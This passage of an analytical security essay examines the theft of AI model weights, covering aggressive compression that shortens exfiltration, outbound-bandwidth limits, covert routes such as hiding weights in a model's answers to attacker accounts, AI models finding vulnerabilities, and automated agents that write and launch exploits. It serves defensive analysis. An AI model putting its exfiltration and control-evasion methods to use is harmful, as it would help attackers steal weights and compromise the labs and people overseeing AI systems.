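The compressed sizes are the main reason to distrust the 93-day figure. Companies already shrink models to run them cheaply, but the smaller models still have to run fast. A thief can accept a slow reconstruction because he does it only once. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced groups of weights with entries from a short list of typical patterns, repeated the process on the remaining errors, and then repaired the damage with a little extra training.

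They tested this on an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Compressed to about 1.15 bits per weight, the model lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data. They report 16-fold compression, though dividing the usual 16 bits by 1.15 gives about 14.

The evidence for larger savings is weaker. A model with 7 billion weights scored 48.5 per cent on the same test at 1.52 bits per weight. With a standard compression method it scored 34 per cent, and guessing would score 25. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160 times, but for that model they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Nobody outside the companies knows how well the method would work on a leading model with trillions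 of weights.

A faster theft gives the defender fewer days to catch the thief. If the defender has a constant chance p of noticing the thief each day, the thief goes unnoticed for T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1 per cent, a theft that takes 93 days succeeds 39 per cent of the time, and one that takes six days succeeds 94 per cent of the time. The defender could make the theft take 93 days again by cutting the limit to about 62 kilobits per second, but this would interfere more with normal work.

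A slow implant is therefore a poor way to steal a model, but it works well for stealing almost anything else, including passwords, keys and research ideas. It can also bring in commands from the attacker. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk on the SL5 project, the speaker noted that a research secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

A stolen key would also unlock any encrypted weights the thief already had, such as a copy that a courier made of a drive travelling between enclaves. The SL5 draft addresses this with a chip that stores its keys internally and decrypts the weights only there, so that an implant elsewhere in the server cannot read the key.

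### Why outgoing limits matter

Most defences fail against an exploit the defender does not know about, but a limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that the company has introduced controls that can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. At the time, Anthropic expected its bandwidth limits eventually to be low enough that stealing model weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems.

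The limit on outbound data has to cover every route out of the data centre. IAPS distinguishes the main network from the management network and from covert channels, and a thief will use whichever has no limit. A hidden radio or a drive in somebody's pocket avoids the network, so the defence also needs shielding and searches at the door.

Companies that sell access to their models have a further difficulty because their systems must send data out all day. An intruder could hide stolen weights in the model's answers to accounts he controls. Brown and colleagues assume that an average text user receives about 5,000 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so 1,000 accounts would receive 30 megabytes a day. Even if every character carried stolen data, a terabyte of weights would take about 91 years to send, or 11 months if compressed 100 times. Images and audio would carry far more data.

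*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves the server to an incoming request, so that an implant can't send data at arbitrary times. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply for the customer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities with links that physically carry data in one direction only. According to RAND, companies could build these facilities today with proven technology, but limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use.

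### AI models that find flaws

When the leaked tools were built, humans did nearly all the work of finding security flaws, and few were good at it. AI systems now do a growing share of that work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of hacking task that a model can complete on its own in 80 per cent of attempts, based on the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months (about 2.8-fold growth a year), and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months (about 5.9-fold). Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start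 of a new trend, and its tests were becoming too easy for the best models.

Tests on isolated tasks are weak evidence of how AI models perform on real software, but some direct evidence exists. According to Wired-Gov, Claude Mythos Preview helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude Opus model had found 22, 14 of them high-severity. Nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were, so the twelvefold increase may overstate the gain in useful exploits.

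Weaker models have improved as well. Forescout, a security company, tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that all of them could do basic vulnerability research in 2026 and that half could produce a working exploit on their own. A year earlier, 93 per cent had failed the exploit tasks.

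Defenders can use the same ability. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used a range of leading models to look for faulty settings in a copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. These problems would also have been useful to an intruder, so the benefit depends on whether defenders find them first.

### Whether zero-days still mark out the top tier

In 2013, having a zero-day was a fair sign that an attacker was a serious state or a very good criminal, but by 2025 it was a weak one. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that Google tried to identify the first users of 42 zero-days that year. Google firmly attributed 15 to spyware companies and their customers, 12 to states (seven of them to China) and nine to criminals. It also thought China had probably used three more, which would bring the states level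 with the spyware companies. Since governments buy commercial spyware, the figures mainly show that a government no longer needs its own experts.

Criminals have also begun to use AI to develop exploits. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker, a criminal group, planned to use it on many victims. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, and that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably interfered with its use. The exploit was much less powerful than ETERNALBLUE, which gave an operator control of a Windows machine without any login.

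Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google recorded 22 zero-days in August 2026, against an average of about eight a month in 2025. Attackers used 141 vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, but Google's researchers said the rise came from fast attacks on known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as quoted by Greig. The August count may be the start of a trend, or it may reflect a cluster of flaws that attackers used together.

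A single zero-day is therefore no longer enough to identify an attacker as a top state. Top states still differ from other attackers in their ability to combine several exploits against a hardened product, stay hidden for years, and physically reach equipment and people. AI helps least with the last of these, because software cannot intercept a parcel or recruit an engineer's colleague.

### How long a stockpile lasts now

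Estimates from before AI suggested that outsiders found roughly 5 to 15 per cent of a stockpile's flaws each year. If that share rises, a large stockpile becomes much harder to maintain. An agency with five zero-days has a 77 per cent chance of keeping them all for a year if each has a 5 per cent chance of being lost, but only a 17 per cent chance if each has a 30 per cent chance of being lost. The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, since nobody has yet published a measurement of how quickly secret exploits expire in the AI era.

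The direction is fairly clear for popular software. Companies disclosed 10,740 vulnerabilities in August 2026, twice as many as in January. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find. Half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). An agency would most want to keep that type secret. Firefox's developers can now fix flaws that a spy agency might once have kept for a decade.

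The effect is probably smaller for firewalls, server management chips and other products whose code outsiders can't read. Their makers can search the code for flaws, but customers are slow to install firmware updates. An attacker who has stolen the source code, as the BRICKSTORM intruders may have done, can also search it with AI and find flaws that honest outsiders are unlikely to.

Zero-days now expire faster, but attackers won't necessarily use fewer of them, because replacements have also become easier to find and an agency that expects to lose an exploit soon has less reason to save it. A leading state might come to depend less on the size of its stockpile and more on how quickly it can refill it. RAND's scenario of an attacker with dozens of zero-days would then be more plausible, though each zero-day would work for less time.

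### The old shortage of operators

In 2011 a shortage of operators apparently left most of the NSA's implants idle. AI has started to remove that limit, at least for simple attacks. Markovic describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system compared web applications before and after a patch, identified the flaw that the patch fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit, all without human involvement. The operator's notes were in Russian, and stolen data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

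Google also found a Chinese-linked group building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage. These systems mostly use stolen passwords and known flaws, and Google's researchers say they "trade stealth for velocity". Many AI-written exploits also don't work. An agency that wants to stay inside an AI laboratory for a year would not run such a system there yet, because a careless command could reveal the whole operation. The researchers expect the systems to become harder to detect as the models improve.

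The staffing limit did little to protect the most important targets, so it protected the people and companies around a laboratory more than the laboratory itself. An agency might not have had time to use the machines it had compromised at a cooling equipment supplier or a small software firm, or an employee's home router. If software can operate thousands of implants and read what they collect, the agency can search all of these for a password or a delivery schedule and save its human operators for the laboratory.
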